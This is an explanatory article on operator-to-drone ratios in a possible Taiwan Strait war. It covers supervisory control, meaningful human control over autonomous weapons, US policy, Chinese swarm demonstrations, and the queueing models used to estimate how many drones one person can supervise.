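# How many drones one operator can supervise in a Taiwan Strait war

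## What does supervising many drones involve?

A drone is an aircraft, boat or ground vehicle with nobody aboard, which people control from elsewhere or which steers itself for at least part of the time. Larger military drones have usually needed a pilot each, and often a crew. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) described the drones of the day as remotely piloted, with relatively little automation. Software has since taken over much of the steering, and armed forces want one person to run a whole group. The idea is part of planning for a war over Taiwan, the self-governing island that China claims, and some militaries say that one person can direct a hundred vehicles or more. The usual shorthand is the operator-to-drone ratio, in which 1:100 means one person controlling a hundred drones.

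Nobody can steer a hundred aircraft by hand, so the operator of a large group sets goals, monitors the drones and intervenes while automation does the moment-to-moment steering. This is called supervisory control. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worked on the concept in the 1970s in research on undersea robots, and later divided the supervisor's role into planning the work, instructing the machine, monitoring it, intervening when something goes wrong, and learning from the result. These tasks mostly follow one another when there is one machine, but they overlap when there are many, because one drone may need a new plan while another needs rescuing.

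### Six jobs on one patrol

In a hypothetical mission, 20 small drones search a stretch of the Taiwan Strait for two hours. All carry cameras, and four also carry a warhead each. The timings below are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

Steering a drone by hand takes all of a person's attention. A pilot who looks away from a small drone flying close to the water may lose it, so 20 hand-flown drones need 20 pilots.

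Assigning tasks takes far less effort. If the software can divide a search area into lanes, the operator only has to draw one box on a map, and the order takes perhaps a minute whether it goes to 20 drones or 200. The effort depends mainly on how often the plan changes. A swarm is a group of drones that coordinate with one another and accept tasks as a group, and it is hard to imagine one operator supervising a very large number of drones without one.

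The work of monitoring drones' health and position grows with their number. An operator who spends three seconds checking each drone's battery, radio link and location on the map can check 20 drones in a minute or 100 in five minutes. With 100 drones, one that strays just after it is checked stays off course for about five minutes, unless an alarm sounds. Alarms shorten the delay, but each one interrupts whatever the operator is doing.

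Identifying targets can take up all of the operator's time on this patrol. Suppose each drone finds a vessel every ten minutes, and the operator needs 30 seconds with the picture to tell a fishing boat from a landing craft. Twenty drones then produce 120 sightings an hour, and looking at them takes the full 60 minutes, leaving no time for anything else.

Operators rarely have to approve strikes, but doing so interrupts all their other work. An operator who spends five minutes deciding whether to attack one boat returns to find ten more sightings waiting. Faults are hard to manage because they cluster. For example, a headwind drains the batteries of all the drones flying into it. If six drones run low together and each takes two minutes to sort out, the last one waits ten minutes.

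A ratio of 1:20 is therefore comfortable for an operator who assigns lanes and glances at a map, but unmanageable for one who must also identify every vessel. The ratio means little unless the reader knows which of these jobs the operator did and which were left to software or other people. Engineers do these calculations more formally by estimating fan-out (how many vehicles one person can operate acceptably) and utilisation (the share of the operator's time that tasks take up).

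### In the loop and on the loop

A drone with a human in the loop waits for a person to approve a strike, while one with a human on the loop strikes unless a person stops it. The first roughly matches what the Pentagon calls "semi-autonomous" weapons, and the second is closest to "operator-supervised" ones, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

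The difference matters most when the operator is busy. Suppose an armed drone finds a boat while its operator is dealing with those six batteries. If the operator is in the loop, the drone circles while it waits for approval and may lose the boat, but if the operator is on the loop, it attacks without waiting and may kill a fishing crew.

By 2015, Horowitz and Scharre had counted at least 30 countries with on-the-loop weapons that defend against incoming missiles, rockets or aircraft when attacks come too fast for a person to answer one by one. People set the rules of engagement for these systems, switch them on, watch them and can switch them off, but do not approve each target. Such a system usually guards one ship, vehicle or base, so it is weak evidence that a person could supervise 20 aircraft in the same way when they are scattered over a strait full of civilian shipping.

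Officials also use the terms loosely. In June 2026 a Defense Department official said that under department policy a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities", as NOTUS reported in *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. Yet the department's categories include weapons that an operator only supervises, as well as other autonomous weapons. The statement is true only if "in the loop" means that a person chose to use the weapon at some point.

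### Workload and awareness

Workload is the demand that tasks place on a person's limited mental and physical capacity. Overload is a workload above the level at which performance is expected to fall. An operator can be overloaded at times even if their average workload is manageable. For example, if an operator has 40 minutes of work every hour but most of it arrives at once, they are overloaded for part of the hour and waiting for the rest.

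Situation awareness, which is separate from workload, is knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. The engineer Mica Endsley set out these three levels in the 1990s. On the patrol, an operator might notice that drone 7 has slowed down, realise that its battery is failing, and foresee a gap in the search line in ten minutes. An operator who only notices the slowdown will react late. Low workload does not guarantee awareness, because an operator who has had nothing to do for an hour may have a poor idea of where everything is when something happens.

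### Who counts in the ratio

The "one" in 1:20 is normally the person giving orders. Other people have to launch, recover and repair the drones, study the pictures and watch for collisions. If the imagined patrol has one person giving orders, four handling launch and recovery, three maintainers, two analysts and a safety officer, it needs 11 people for 20 aircraft, or fewer than two drones per person. If it runs around the clock in eight-hour shifts, it needs three people a day just to give orders.

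Both figures are legitimate. Counting the people who give orders helps show whether one person can keep up, while counting everyone needed helps show whether a force short of soldiers gains anything. The two get confused when a planner moves work from one group to the other. Handing all 120 hourly sightings to the analysts makes the operator's 1:20 ratio achievable, but the work still occupies somebody for the whole hour.

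Armed forces already split decisions this way. Horowitz and Scharre describe a planned air strike on a fixed target, in which lawyers, staff and commanders may choose and authorise the target long before take-off, and the pilot is responsible only for carrying out the mission. Counting pilots per aircraft would therefore miss most of the people who exercised judgment.

The drone count in the ratio needs the same care. Twenty drones may mean 20 in the air at once, 20 launched over a day, or 20 in the inventory, including six under repair. Supervising 20 drones during a five-minute peak also differs from supervising 20 for a whole shift.

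### Four tests of meaningful supervision

A human operator can fire a weapon without making an informed decision. Horowitz and Scharre give the example of someone who sits in a room and fires a weapon by pressing a button every time a light bulb goes on, with no idea of the target or the consequences. The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, use the same example to argue that being in the loop is not enough for meaningful control. The person may lack information or options, be unable to respond properly under the circumstances, or not understand what the machine can do.

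Supervision is meaningful when the operator has enough information, time, understanding and power to intervene for their decisions to change what the vehicles do. These four tests draw on a debate about "meaningful human control", a phrase that the campaign group Article 36 introduced in 2013. Horowitz and Scharre divide control somewhat differently, into three components: informed and conscious decisions, enough information to ensure that the action is lawful, and a properly tested weapon in the hands of trained people.

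Early proposals set the information test impossibly high. In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group that campaigns on autonomous weapons, held that a commander must have "full contextual and situational awareness of the target area". Horowitz and Scharre objected that people have fought without such awareness since at least the invention of the catapult. They preferred Article 36's word, "adequate", and took it to mean enough knowledge of the target, the weapon and the context to judge whether an attack is lawful. For the patrol, a dot on a map labelled "landing craft" is probably not enough, but the picture, the vessel's course and the software's basis for the label might be.

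The time an operator needs to make a decision cannot be set as a fixed number of minutes. The same committee wanted "sufficient time for deliberation", but a fighter pilot may have only seconds to decide whether to fire, and Horowitz and Scharre still regard the pilot as in control. The pilot has only one engagement to handle in those seconds, while the patrol operator has 19 other drones to supervise, so the useful test is whether the operator's other work leaves enough time for each decision. Cook's *Taming Killer Robots* also lists time as one of three factors for judging human control, with geography and discernment.

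A person can have plenty of information without understanding the situation, and understanding is harder to observe. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading a US Army Ranger platoon in a long firefight in Afghanistan in August 2009. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, snipers reported seeing movement through their scopes, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised fire, but it went to the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. This is one officer's account and involves no drones, but it shows that several reports can agree and still support a false picture. Ramos thinks software that flags contradictions might have changed the outcome, but still argues against removing people from lethal decisions.

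An operator must also understand the machine. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies perfectly. It was detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs. Someone who had seen only its correct answers would have had no reason to expect it to fail on a husky in the snow. A supervisor of 20 drones who sees only labels is in the same position. The supervisor is also under pressure to accept those labels, which encourages automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough.

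Power to intervene is the most disputed of the four. The robot arms control committee wanted a means to suspend or abort any attack rapidly. Horowitz and Scharre reject that as a general rule because a thrown rock cannot be recalled, and neither can many accepted modern missiles. Their objection is sound for munitions in flight. It has less force for a drone that patrols for two hours before anyone releases a weapon, and they count the ability to switch off an automated defence as part of human control over it. For an armed drone, the test applies until the last moment a person could call off the attack. With a drone that destroys itself on impact, that moment may come seconds before impact or, if the radio link is gone, at launch.

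The four tests are narrower than meaningful human control as the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven define it. Their first condition, "tracking", requires a system to respond to the moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Their second, "tracing", requires at least one person involved in the system's design or use to be in a position to understand its capabilities and effects, and to see that others may hold them responsible. Those people may be designers or commanders, so a weapon could in principle satisfy both conditions while the operator on shift fails all four tests.

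How worrying this is depends on when a person must decide on an attack, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven review two answers. Peter Asaro and others hold that an operator must decide on each attack close to the time it happens. On that view, the number of attacks one person can properly weigh limits how many drones that person can supervise. Roorda answers that no operator need take part at the moment of attack if commanders followed sound targeting procedures, such as NATO's, before they deployed the weapon. High ratios of drones to operators then seem less troubling, because most of the judgment came earlier. The two philosophers accept that people can exercise control from a distance in time and space, but doubt that existing procedures will be enough for every future weapon.

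### What US policy requires

American policy does not specify how many drones one operator may supervise. The Department of Defense's governing directive on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let the people in charge exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The 2023 revision kept the phrase, and Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the revision as a missed opportunity to clear up the original's ambiguities.

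The department is revising the directive again. A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 gave it 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defense secretary to express concern. Gallego (2026) noted that the existing procedures ensure that weapons "are geographically delimited in use" and "allow for termination". The second requirement is close to the power to intervene. The government had published no new version by late September, according to 谭 (2026), *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a dispatch from the Chinese news agency Xinhua, so the 2023 wording was still the latest in public.

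Congress may write the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee included it in its draft of the annual defense bill in June 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. NOTUS found that the draft does not specify what that judgment would involve.

Neither the directive nor the phrase sets an operator-to-drone ratio, and there is a reasonable case for leaving one out, since any single cap would be too strict for an operator who assigns search lanes and too loose for one who approves strikes. Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official, told NOTUS that its drafters meant it to adapt to new technology. But without a ratio, a commander could give one operator a hundred armed drones without breaching any numerical limit. The Department of Defense also excludes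 unarmed platforms from the directive. On the imagined patrol, the directive would plainly cover the four drones with warheads. Whether it would cover the other 16, which only find and report the boats that those four attack, depends on what counts as part of the weapon system. CSIS argues that the software joining sensors to weapons should count as a weapon system.

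## How many drones per operator do the plans for the Taiwan Strait assume?

No official Chinese, American or Taiwanese ratio of operators to drones for a war over Taiwan is publicly known. The two large figures in circulation, 96 drones per person and more than 200 per person, both come from Chinese state television. American officials have announced how many drones they want and how much they would spend on them. Taiwan's government has proposed budgets, and companies working there have described tests.

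Plans, demonstrations and claims deserve different amounts of trust. A plan describes how a force intends to fight, a demonstration is a staged event, and a claim is a statement about what a system could do. News reports often don't distinguish between them, so a headline saying that one soldier controls 200 drones may be based on a flight of 200 drones, a flight of 20, or an engineer's estimate.

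### One soldier and 200 drones

China's state broadcaster, CCTV, reported on January 20, 2026 that a single soldier could control a swarm of more than 200 drones, according to Morris, Gao and Cheng (2026), who follow the Chinese military for the Asia Society. CCTV's report described a test by the National University of Defense Technology, which is part of the People's Liberation Army (PLA).

The drones are fixed-wing aircraft that launch from vehicles. Each Swarm I vehicle can launch 48, according to 3DTested's *China reveals 200-strong AI drone swarm*. A swarm of more than 200 therefore needs at least five vehicles. In the air, the drones exchange information and divide scouting, jamming, decoy and attack roles among themselves, and each drone can switch roles.

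Outlets disagreed about what the broadcast showed. DroneXL (2026), a trade news site, wrote that the footage showed one operator directing 200 drones. Rediff's *One operator, 200 drones* (2026) quotes a more careful sentence from CCTV: "Even a single person can control a swarm of more than 200". That sentence describes a capability, and it would still reflect what the engineers believed even if fewer drones flew that day. Rediff also describes more than one researcher watching the status of multiple drones on a screen.

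The coverage does not list the soldier's tasks. DroneXL infers that the soldier sets objectives and monitors status while algorithms handle flight paths, collision avoidance and the division of tasks. That is probably right, since nobody could do the algorithms' share by hand for 200 aircraft. The inference does not cover who identifies targets or who approves strikes, the jobs that could overwhelm or interrupt the operator of the imagined 20-drone patrol.

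Several reports said that the swarm keeps operating when it loses contact with its operator. Xiang Xiaojia, a researcher at the university, made a narrower claim to CCTV, saying that the team had tested an anti-jamming algorithm amid electromagnetic interference and that drones using it could still plan their own paths and search an area. 3DTested went further, saying that the drones could operate "even without contact from an operator". Xiang's quoted words mention searching but not attacking. If the drones can also attack after losing contact, the soldier cannot intervene at that point, however many drones each operator supervises.

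DroneXL says the test "almost certainly" took place in a controlled environment, with clear skies and coordinates mapped beforehand. This is a guess, but a reasonable one for a televised test. The coverage gives no failure rate and no figure for how often the soldier had to step in.

The broadcast is also weak evidence about a Taiwan campaign. According to 3DTested, the newer Swarm II drones have a top speed of 100 kilometres an hour and can fly for more than an hour. The strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest, so drones like these launched from the mainland would have little or no time to search or fight once they arrived. It would make more sense to launch them from ships, or from vehicles already ashore.

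There are better signs that the PLA means to use drones in large numbers. Morris and colleagues find it most noteworthy that the PLA now includes drone warfare in its annual training requirements, rather than holding one-off exercises. In footage from early January, a navy unit practised against several waves of attack drones. *Machines in the Alleyways*, a notice from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, summarises an article on PLA-linked research into lethal swarms for fighting in cities, particularly in a conflict over Taiwan. The research aims to make strikes possible with minimal human oversight. If it succeeds, a ratio of 1:200 would be a very poor measure of supervision, because the one operator would be doing so little of it.

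### Atlas and the claim of one person for 96

Two months later CCTV showed a different system, Atlas, made up of a launch vehicle called Swarm-2, a command vehicle and a support vehicle. The launch vehicle carries the logo of China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned defence company. It holds 48 fixed-wing drones and releases one every three seconds to avoid collisions. A single operator can control up to 96 drones, according to CCTV's *China-Drone Swarm Operations System* (2026), the script and shot list for a clip the broadcaster distributed abroad.

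The 79-second clip shows drones leaving the launcher, an operator at work, screens with the test range and the swarm, and a drone striking a target. It ends with more drones in flight and an animation of a swarm. At three-second intervals, a full launcher takes 2 minutes and 21 seconds to empty, so the clip is too short to show one complete launch in real time, and 96 drones require two launchers.

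The strike was a small test of supervision, since the clip shows one attack on one target. The organisers set up three similar-looking targets on a range, and the system picked out the one that was a command vehicle. An engineer, Zhang Wei, says in the clip that the swarm identified it autonomously and that an autonomous strike comes next. As one drone closes in, Zhang adds, "Let's see if it can hit it." The script does not show whether the operator checked the identification, approved the attack or could have stopped it.

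The script leaves out other things that bear on the ratio:

- how many drones flew together, as opposed to how many the system can hold
- what the operator did during the flight, and for how long
- whether anyone tried to jam the drones or shoot them down
- how many drones failed, missed or picked the wrong target in other runs

The images of drones in dense formation are not strong evidence for a high ratio of drones to operators either. One operator can direct a formation with a single order, and CCTV says the drones' own software keeps them apart and corrects for gusts. Flying 96 aircraft as a block may therefore be no harder for the operator than flying 20. The operator's work grows when the drones scatter, find different things and need different decisions, which the clip does not show.

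The figure of 96 may not apply to one person. Army Recognition's *China's New Atlas Drone Swarm System Demonstrates How Algorithm-Driven Warfare Becomes Operational* cites the state newspaper *Global Times* as saying that one command vehicle can control up to 96 drones, and later gives the same number for a single operator. Both can be true if one person in the vehicle controls all the drones, but the vehicle may well hold several people, and Army Recognition does not give the size of its crew. Besides the command vehicle, a full swarm needs two launch vehicles and presumably a support vehicle. If each of these four vehicles has only a driver, and one of the drivers doubles as the operator, the unit has four people and at most 24 drones per person.

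CETC's engineers go further than the claim about one operator. Hosford (2026), in *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion*, quotes them as saying in a state television video that the drones can finish a mission together "even with zero signal" and "operate entirely on their own without human controls". Hosford, writing for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, thinks that similar claims from Chinese civilian companies lend CETC's some credibility. Those claims may show that the technology is plausible, but several companies advertising the same feature does not test whether it works. With zero signal, nobody is supervising the drones, so the ratio of one operator to 96 drones applies only while the link works.

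In September 2026, CETC's Intelligent Technology Research Institute published an article warning that hundreds of drones flying together easily impress people, but that looking impressive is not the same as being effective in combat. Liang (2026) reports the article for *Global Times* in *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors*. CETC lists five abilities that a swarm needs in battle: surviving, understanding its surroundings, planning, carrying out the mission, and learning. It says that China has made significant progress in all five, but that mixed groups of air, ground and sea drones do not yet hold up well where an enemy disrupts them. It also says that swarms need to get better at noticing small targets against a cluttered background, and that tactics against an opponent who adapts are still exploratory. Fishing boats in the strait fit that description of small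 targets.

CETC also complains of duplicated projects and excessive hype in the industry, and asks for more realistic drills. A company that sells swarms has little reason to invent such shortcomings, so the list is more persuasive than the television clips. However, all five abilities are the swarm's, and in Liang's account the things to evaluate do not include the operator's workload or how well the operator understands what the swarm is doing.

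### American plans count drones, not operators

The American idea closest to a plan for the strait is called "Hellscape". Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands US forces in the Indo-Pacific, told *The Washington Post* in June 2024 that he wanted to turn the strait into an "unmanned hellscape". Thousands of uncrewed submarines, boats and aircraft would meet a Chinese invasion fleet as it set out and harass it for about a month while other forces prepared. Paparo said that some of the capabilities were classified, and he did not say how many operators the plan would need.

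The drones were supposed to come from Replicator, a programme that Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, announced in August 2023. She promised several thousand cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. The target was for machines, but personnel were also a concern from the start. *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023), an Associated Press report, mentions "immense technological and personnel challenges" in its summary line.

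Replicator had problems, and the Pentagon moved it to a new body, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. Drawing on a September 2025 *Wall Street Journal* report, DroneXL lists an uncrewed boat that drifted after its steering failed, a delayed drone launch, and target-recognition software that failed on boats during drills. Getting drones from different manufacturers to work together was harder. An opinion article in Defense One (2026) likewise says that Replicator's drones were hard to integrate with existing command systems.

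An operator who can manage 50 identical aircraft through one screen may not be able to manage ten each of five types through five screens. The Chinese figures of 96 and 200 are for fixed-wing drones, and CETC says the mature part of the technology is swarms of a single type. A hellscape of submarines, boats and aircraft from many companies would be closer to what CETC still regards as unsolved. American planners therefore could not simply borrow the Chinese numbers, even if both are accurate.

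Funding is now the clearest sign of American intentions. The White House requested $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, according to the Defense One article, an increase of nearly 24,000 percent in one fiscal year, which implies roughly $230 million the year before. Breaking Defense's *Shield AI tapped to integrate autonomous software on LUCAS drone* (2026) reported that in May 2026 the software company Shield AI announced a Pentagon contract to put its autonomy software, Hivemind, on LUCAS, a low-cost attack drone that destroys itself on impact. The contract is part of a pilot programme for fielding swarms, and the company planned to demonstrate swarming later that year.

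On September 30, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command and a temporary team, Project Agincourt, to prepare for it over the following year. Vincent (2026) reports in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* that Hegseth wants the command to link drone purchasing with use in the field, so that troops and engineers can adapt drones quickly. The command is separate from a similarly named one that US Southern Command, which covers Latin America, announced in the spring, according to another Defense One (2026) article.

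*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a one-page memo, dated November 30, that set the command's timetable. The Pentagon intends to send President Trump its choice of commander by January 7, 2027, and the command is due to begin limited operations by October 1, 2027. According to the memo, the command's mission is to build cheap uncrewed capabilities that the military can scale up and to win "the cost exchange", which means destroying things that cost more than the drones do.

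These announcements treat operators as a staffing problem and give no number of drones per operator. Hegseth called for new career paths for "autonomous warfighters", and the memo set December 4 as the date for directing the services on robotics careers. Project Agincourt's leaders said in an October open letter that they would measure success by how fast a battlefield problem gets a working solution that can be scaled up, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon's Project Agincourt Unveils Roadmap for Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). The Pentagon is also running a competition for software that would let one operator direct a mixed fleet, but Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) does not give the fleet's size.

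*Army creates autonomy command amid Hegseth's robo-warfare push* (Demarest, 2026) describes a memo that sets up an Army command for autonomous systems and extends two specialist jobs to all units that could use them. One is the tactical drone specialist, which the Army described in August as its newest role. The Army seems to expect to need more drone crews, but the number of drones per operator could still be high if the number of drones grows faster than the number of people. The services will eventually have to decide how many specialists each drone unit gets, and those staffing tables will imply a ratio even if nobody announces one.

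### Taiwan has tests and budgets but no stated crew sizes

In Taiwan's best-known swarm test, held off Pingtung in the south of the island, Hivemind software directed SeaShark 600 and SeaShark 800 drone boats, built by the Taiwanese company Thunder Tiger. The software planned its own route using radar, cameras and ship-tracking signals. It found the search area, detected an object worth investigating and coordinated the boats' response. The boats then guided another vessel away from the area. TechRadar's *Hivemind AI takes command of drone boats* reported the exercise in August 2026.

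According to TechRadar, the test was meant to find out whether one AI system could manage several boats. That ratio of software to boats doesn't show how many people were watching or what they could have stopped, and the article gives neither the number of boats nor the number of operators. Guiding a ship away is also a decision with consequences, even when nobody fires, because the ship's crew may misread what the boats are doing. A person may have approved the manoeuvre, but TechRadar credits it to the boats and the software.

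Taiwan's Ocean Affairs Council, which oversees maritime policy, and National Cheng Kung University are developing a drone swarm that the coast guard may use to counter Chinese pressure short of war, such as damage to undersea cables. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan working on autonomous drone swarms* (October 2026) reports that the university has simulated two fleets of ten aircraft flying at the same time and is working towards flight trials at sea. The article does not give a ratio of operators to drones, and describes the aim as fleets that carry out missions without human intervention. The ratio would be 1:10 with one operator for each fleet, or 1:20 with one for both. The work is at an early stage and concerns peacetime patrols more than an invasion.

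Reports on Taiwan's drone purchases contain even less information about crews. Raymond Greene, the senior American diplomat in Taipei, said in July 2026 that nothing would deter conflict better than making Taiwan "a hornet's nest of air, surface, and subsurface drones". In May, parliament had approved only two-thirds of the T$1.25 trillion ($40 billion) in extra defence spending that President Lai Ching-te wanted, and reserved the money for American arms. The government then proposed a separate T$210 billion ($6.59 billion) package for surveillance drones, coastal attack drones and small drone boats until the end of 2031. The main opposition party responded with a plan capped at T$240 billion over six years and T$40 billion in any one year. *Taiwan needs a ‘hornet’s nest’ of drones to deter conflict* (Blanchard, 2026) reports these sums but gives no figures for operators. Tom's Hardware reports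 that Taiwan has also received its first American V-BAT reconnaissance drones, but does not mention crews.

### Why planners want high ratios

A high ratio is attractive because it reduces the number of operators needed. If 1,000 drones are active over the strait at once, they need 1,000 operators per shift at one operator per drone, 100 at 1:10, and ten at 1:100. Operating around the clock in eight-hour shifts triples each number.

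The imagined patrol in the strait had ten support staff for every 20 drones. At the same rate, 1,000 drones would need 500 support staff per shift, however many drones each operator controls.

| Ratio | Operators per shift | Operators per day, three shifts | Operators and support staff per shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 1,500 |
| 1:10 | 100 | 300 | 600 |
| 1:100 | 10 | 30 | 510 |
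| 1:200 | 5 | 15 | 505 |

The first increase in drones per operator saves the most people. Going from 1:1 to 1:10 frees 900 operators per shift, going from there to 1:100 frees another 90, and doubling the ratio to 1:200 frees five more. When support staff are counted too, the move from 1:10 to 1:100 reduces the whole force by only 15 percent. On these numbers, a military short of people has a very good reason to give up one pilot per drone, but a much weaker reason to go from ten drones per person to a hundred unless it also finds a way to do without most of the support staff.

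A higher ratio saves a larger share of personnel when the drones destroy themselves on impact, as LUCAS does. These drones need no recovery crew and little maintenance between flights, so operators make up more of the people involved. The number of operators saved also grows with the size of the fleet. With 10,000 drones active at once, moving from 10 drones per operator to 100 frees 900 operators per shift.

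If each drone launched from a Swarm-2 vehicle needed its own pilot, 48 pilots would have to be at their controls and take over their aircraft within two and a half minutes. Hosford expects swarms with more AI to let the PLA use more drones without more people or training, and perhaps with fewer people and less training. DroneXL similarly argues that replacing dozens of pilots with one commander simplifies logistics and speeds up deployment.

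These savings are real only if people no longer have to do the work. On the imagined patrol, each drone found a vessel every ten minutes and a person needed 30 seconds to identify it. A thousand such drones would produce 6,000 sightings an hour, enough to occupy 50 people full time. If ten operators did this work themselves at 1:100, each would face 600 sightings an hour, or one every six seconds, and have no time left to assign tasks, deal with faults or consider a strike. A planner who assumes 1:100 for a thousand drones like these is therefore either relying on software to tell fishing boats from landing craft or leaving about 50 analysts out of the ratio.

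## How is the limit on one operator calculated?

Researchers use two lengths of time to estimate how many drones one person can supervise. Interaction time is how long an operator must attend to one drone before leaving it alone. Neglect time is how long the drone then keeps performing acceptably by itself.

Suppose each drone in a group needs 30 seconds of attention every 20 minutes, half the load that identifying vessels put on the operator in the imagined patrol. The operator can help 40 drones, one after another, before the first needs help again. The number of drones one person can manage is called fan-out.

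### What fan-out counts

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, start from the share of a person's time that one robot takes up. In the example a drone takes 30 seconds out of every 1,200, or 2.5 percent. Fan-out is one divided by that share, which works out as:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

The 20-minute cycle includes the 30 seconds of attention, so neglect time is 19 and a half minutes, or 1,170 seconds. Dividing that by 30 gives 39, the number of drones that can operate unattended at any moment. The "plus one" is the drone the operator is attending to.

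Neglect time depends on what performance counts as acceptable. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that drives on a compass heading until it meets a tree or a rock, then stops and waits for instructions. More obstacles shorten its neglect time. A slower robot has a longer neglect time because it takes longer to reach the next obstacle, but it also takes longer to reach its destination. A drone maker could likewise raise fan-out by lowering the standard for what the drones must achieve while unattended. An operator who doubts the software will step in sooner, which also shortens neglect time.

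Interaction time includes choosing which robot to help, working out what is happening to it, deciding what it should do and giving the order. Olsen and Goodrich expect thinking to take up most of this time in most cases, and nobody can see exactly when a person is thinking about a particular robot. They therefore suggest calculating interaction time from fan-out and neglect time. An experimenter can give someone more robots than they can use, count how many are performing acceptably on average, and treat that number as the fan-out. If fan-out is 40 and neglect time is 1,170 seconds, interaction time must be 30 seconds. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood also computed interaction effort from such measurements.

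A measured fan-out can also be low because there isn't enough work for more robots. Two targets, for example, need no more than two robots, however capable the operator is. Estimates are also hard to compare across studies. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007), in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, reviewed studies of one person controlling several vehicles and found that the meaning of "control" and the amount of automation varied between them.

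### Why 40 drones are too many

Forty drones produce 20 minutes of work every 20 minutes, so the operator's utilisation, the share of their time taken up, is 100 percent. A hundred drones produce 50 minutes of work in the same period, or 250 percent of one person's time. Better scheduling can't make that fit, so the operator would have to work faster, ignore some requests or get help.

One operator can manage even 40 drones only if each drone needs help just as the operator finishes with the last. If requests arrive at random, some come while the operator is busy, and those drones have to wait. At other times the operator is idle and can't use that time to handle later requests.

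Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives a way to estimate the delay. Saephan and Sadler (2025), in *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations*, apply one of its simplest models to a remote pilot with several aircraft. The pilot is a single server, like a shop with one till. Requests arrive at random, the time each one takes varies randomly around an average, and the line can grow without limit. The average wait before the pilot starts on a request is:

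average wait = utilisation ÷ (1 − utilisation) × average handling time

With a handling time of 30 seconds, the formula gives these waits for the drones in the example. The last column shows how far a drone would fly during each wait at 150 kilometres an hour.

| Drones | Utilisation | Average wait | Distance flown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 30 seconds | 1.3 km |
| 28 | 70% | 70 seconds | 2.9 km |
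| 32 | 80% | 120 seconds | 5 km |
| 36 | 90% | 270 seconds | 11 km |
| 38 | 95% | 570 seconds | 24 km |

Going from 28 drones to 36 adds less than a third to the operator's work but almost quadruples the average wait. At 40 drones, the queue of requests keeps growing. Some requests also wait much longer than the average. With 28 drones, three requests in ten get attention immediately, but about one in nine waits more than three minutes.

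Seventy seconds matter little when a drone is circling over empty water, but they may matter a great deal when it has strayed towards an airliner's route or is following a fast boat that the operator has to identify.

The waits grow just as steeply in Saephan and Sadler's own case, a pilot making radio calls to air traffic control for a fleet of air taxis. They took call lengths from recordings of pilots in an earlier simulation, then simulated 1,000 half-hour sessions for each fleet size. With ten aircraft, the pilot was busy 68 percent of the time and calls waited an average of 30 seconds. With 12, the pilot was busy 80 percent of the time and calls waited 56 seconds. In one session with 12 aircraft, the pilot would have had to make calls for eleven and a half minutes without a break. The sessions covered only radio calls, so a pilot with other duties would reach the same workload and waits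 with fewer aircraft.

### Where the 70 percent ceiling comes from

Researchers often put the practical limit on utilisation at about 70 percent. At that limit, one operator in the example can supervise 28 drones, so a hundred drones would need four operators.

In *Workload Modeling using Time Windows and Utilization in an Air Traffic Control*, Lee, Kolling and Lewis trace the 70 percent figure to work on air traffic controllers that David Schmidt published in 1978. Schmidt treated the controller as the server in a queue and found that delays climbed quickly as utilisation rose from 65 to 75 percent. In the simple queue above, the average wait similarly rises from a little under twice the handling time at 65 percent to three times at 75 percent. But the increase is smooth, with no sudden change at 70 percent, so the right limit depends on how long the drones can safely wait. A commander could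 accept 80 percent if they can wait two minutes, but would have to stay nearer 50 percent if they cannot wait 40 seconds.

Later experiments measured how being busy affects people's performance. In a 2007 experiment by Cummings and Guerlain, in which people redirected cruise missiles in flight, performance fell significantly once they were busy more than 70 percent of the time. A similar effect appeared in 2010 among people using planning software to control several drones. Lee and colleagues call the finding robust, but their own results show no particular change at 70 percent. They had 28 students adjust the speed of simulated aircraft to prevent collisions. The share of wrong decisions rose steadily, from about 28 percent when the students had been busy a third of the time to about 36 percent when they had been busy 90 percent of the time.

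That experiment does not rule out a threshold, because the researchers fitted a straight line to their results, and a straight line cannot show one. Every session was also 90 percent busy overall. The low readings came just after short breaks, so they show little about how someone performs over a whole shift at 50 or 60 percent.

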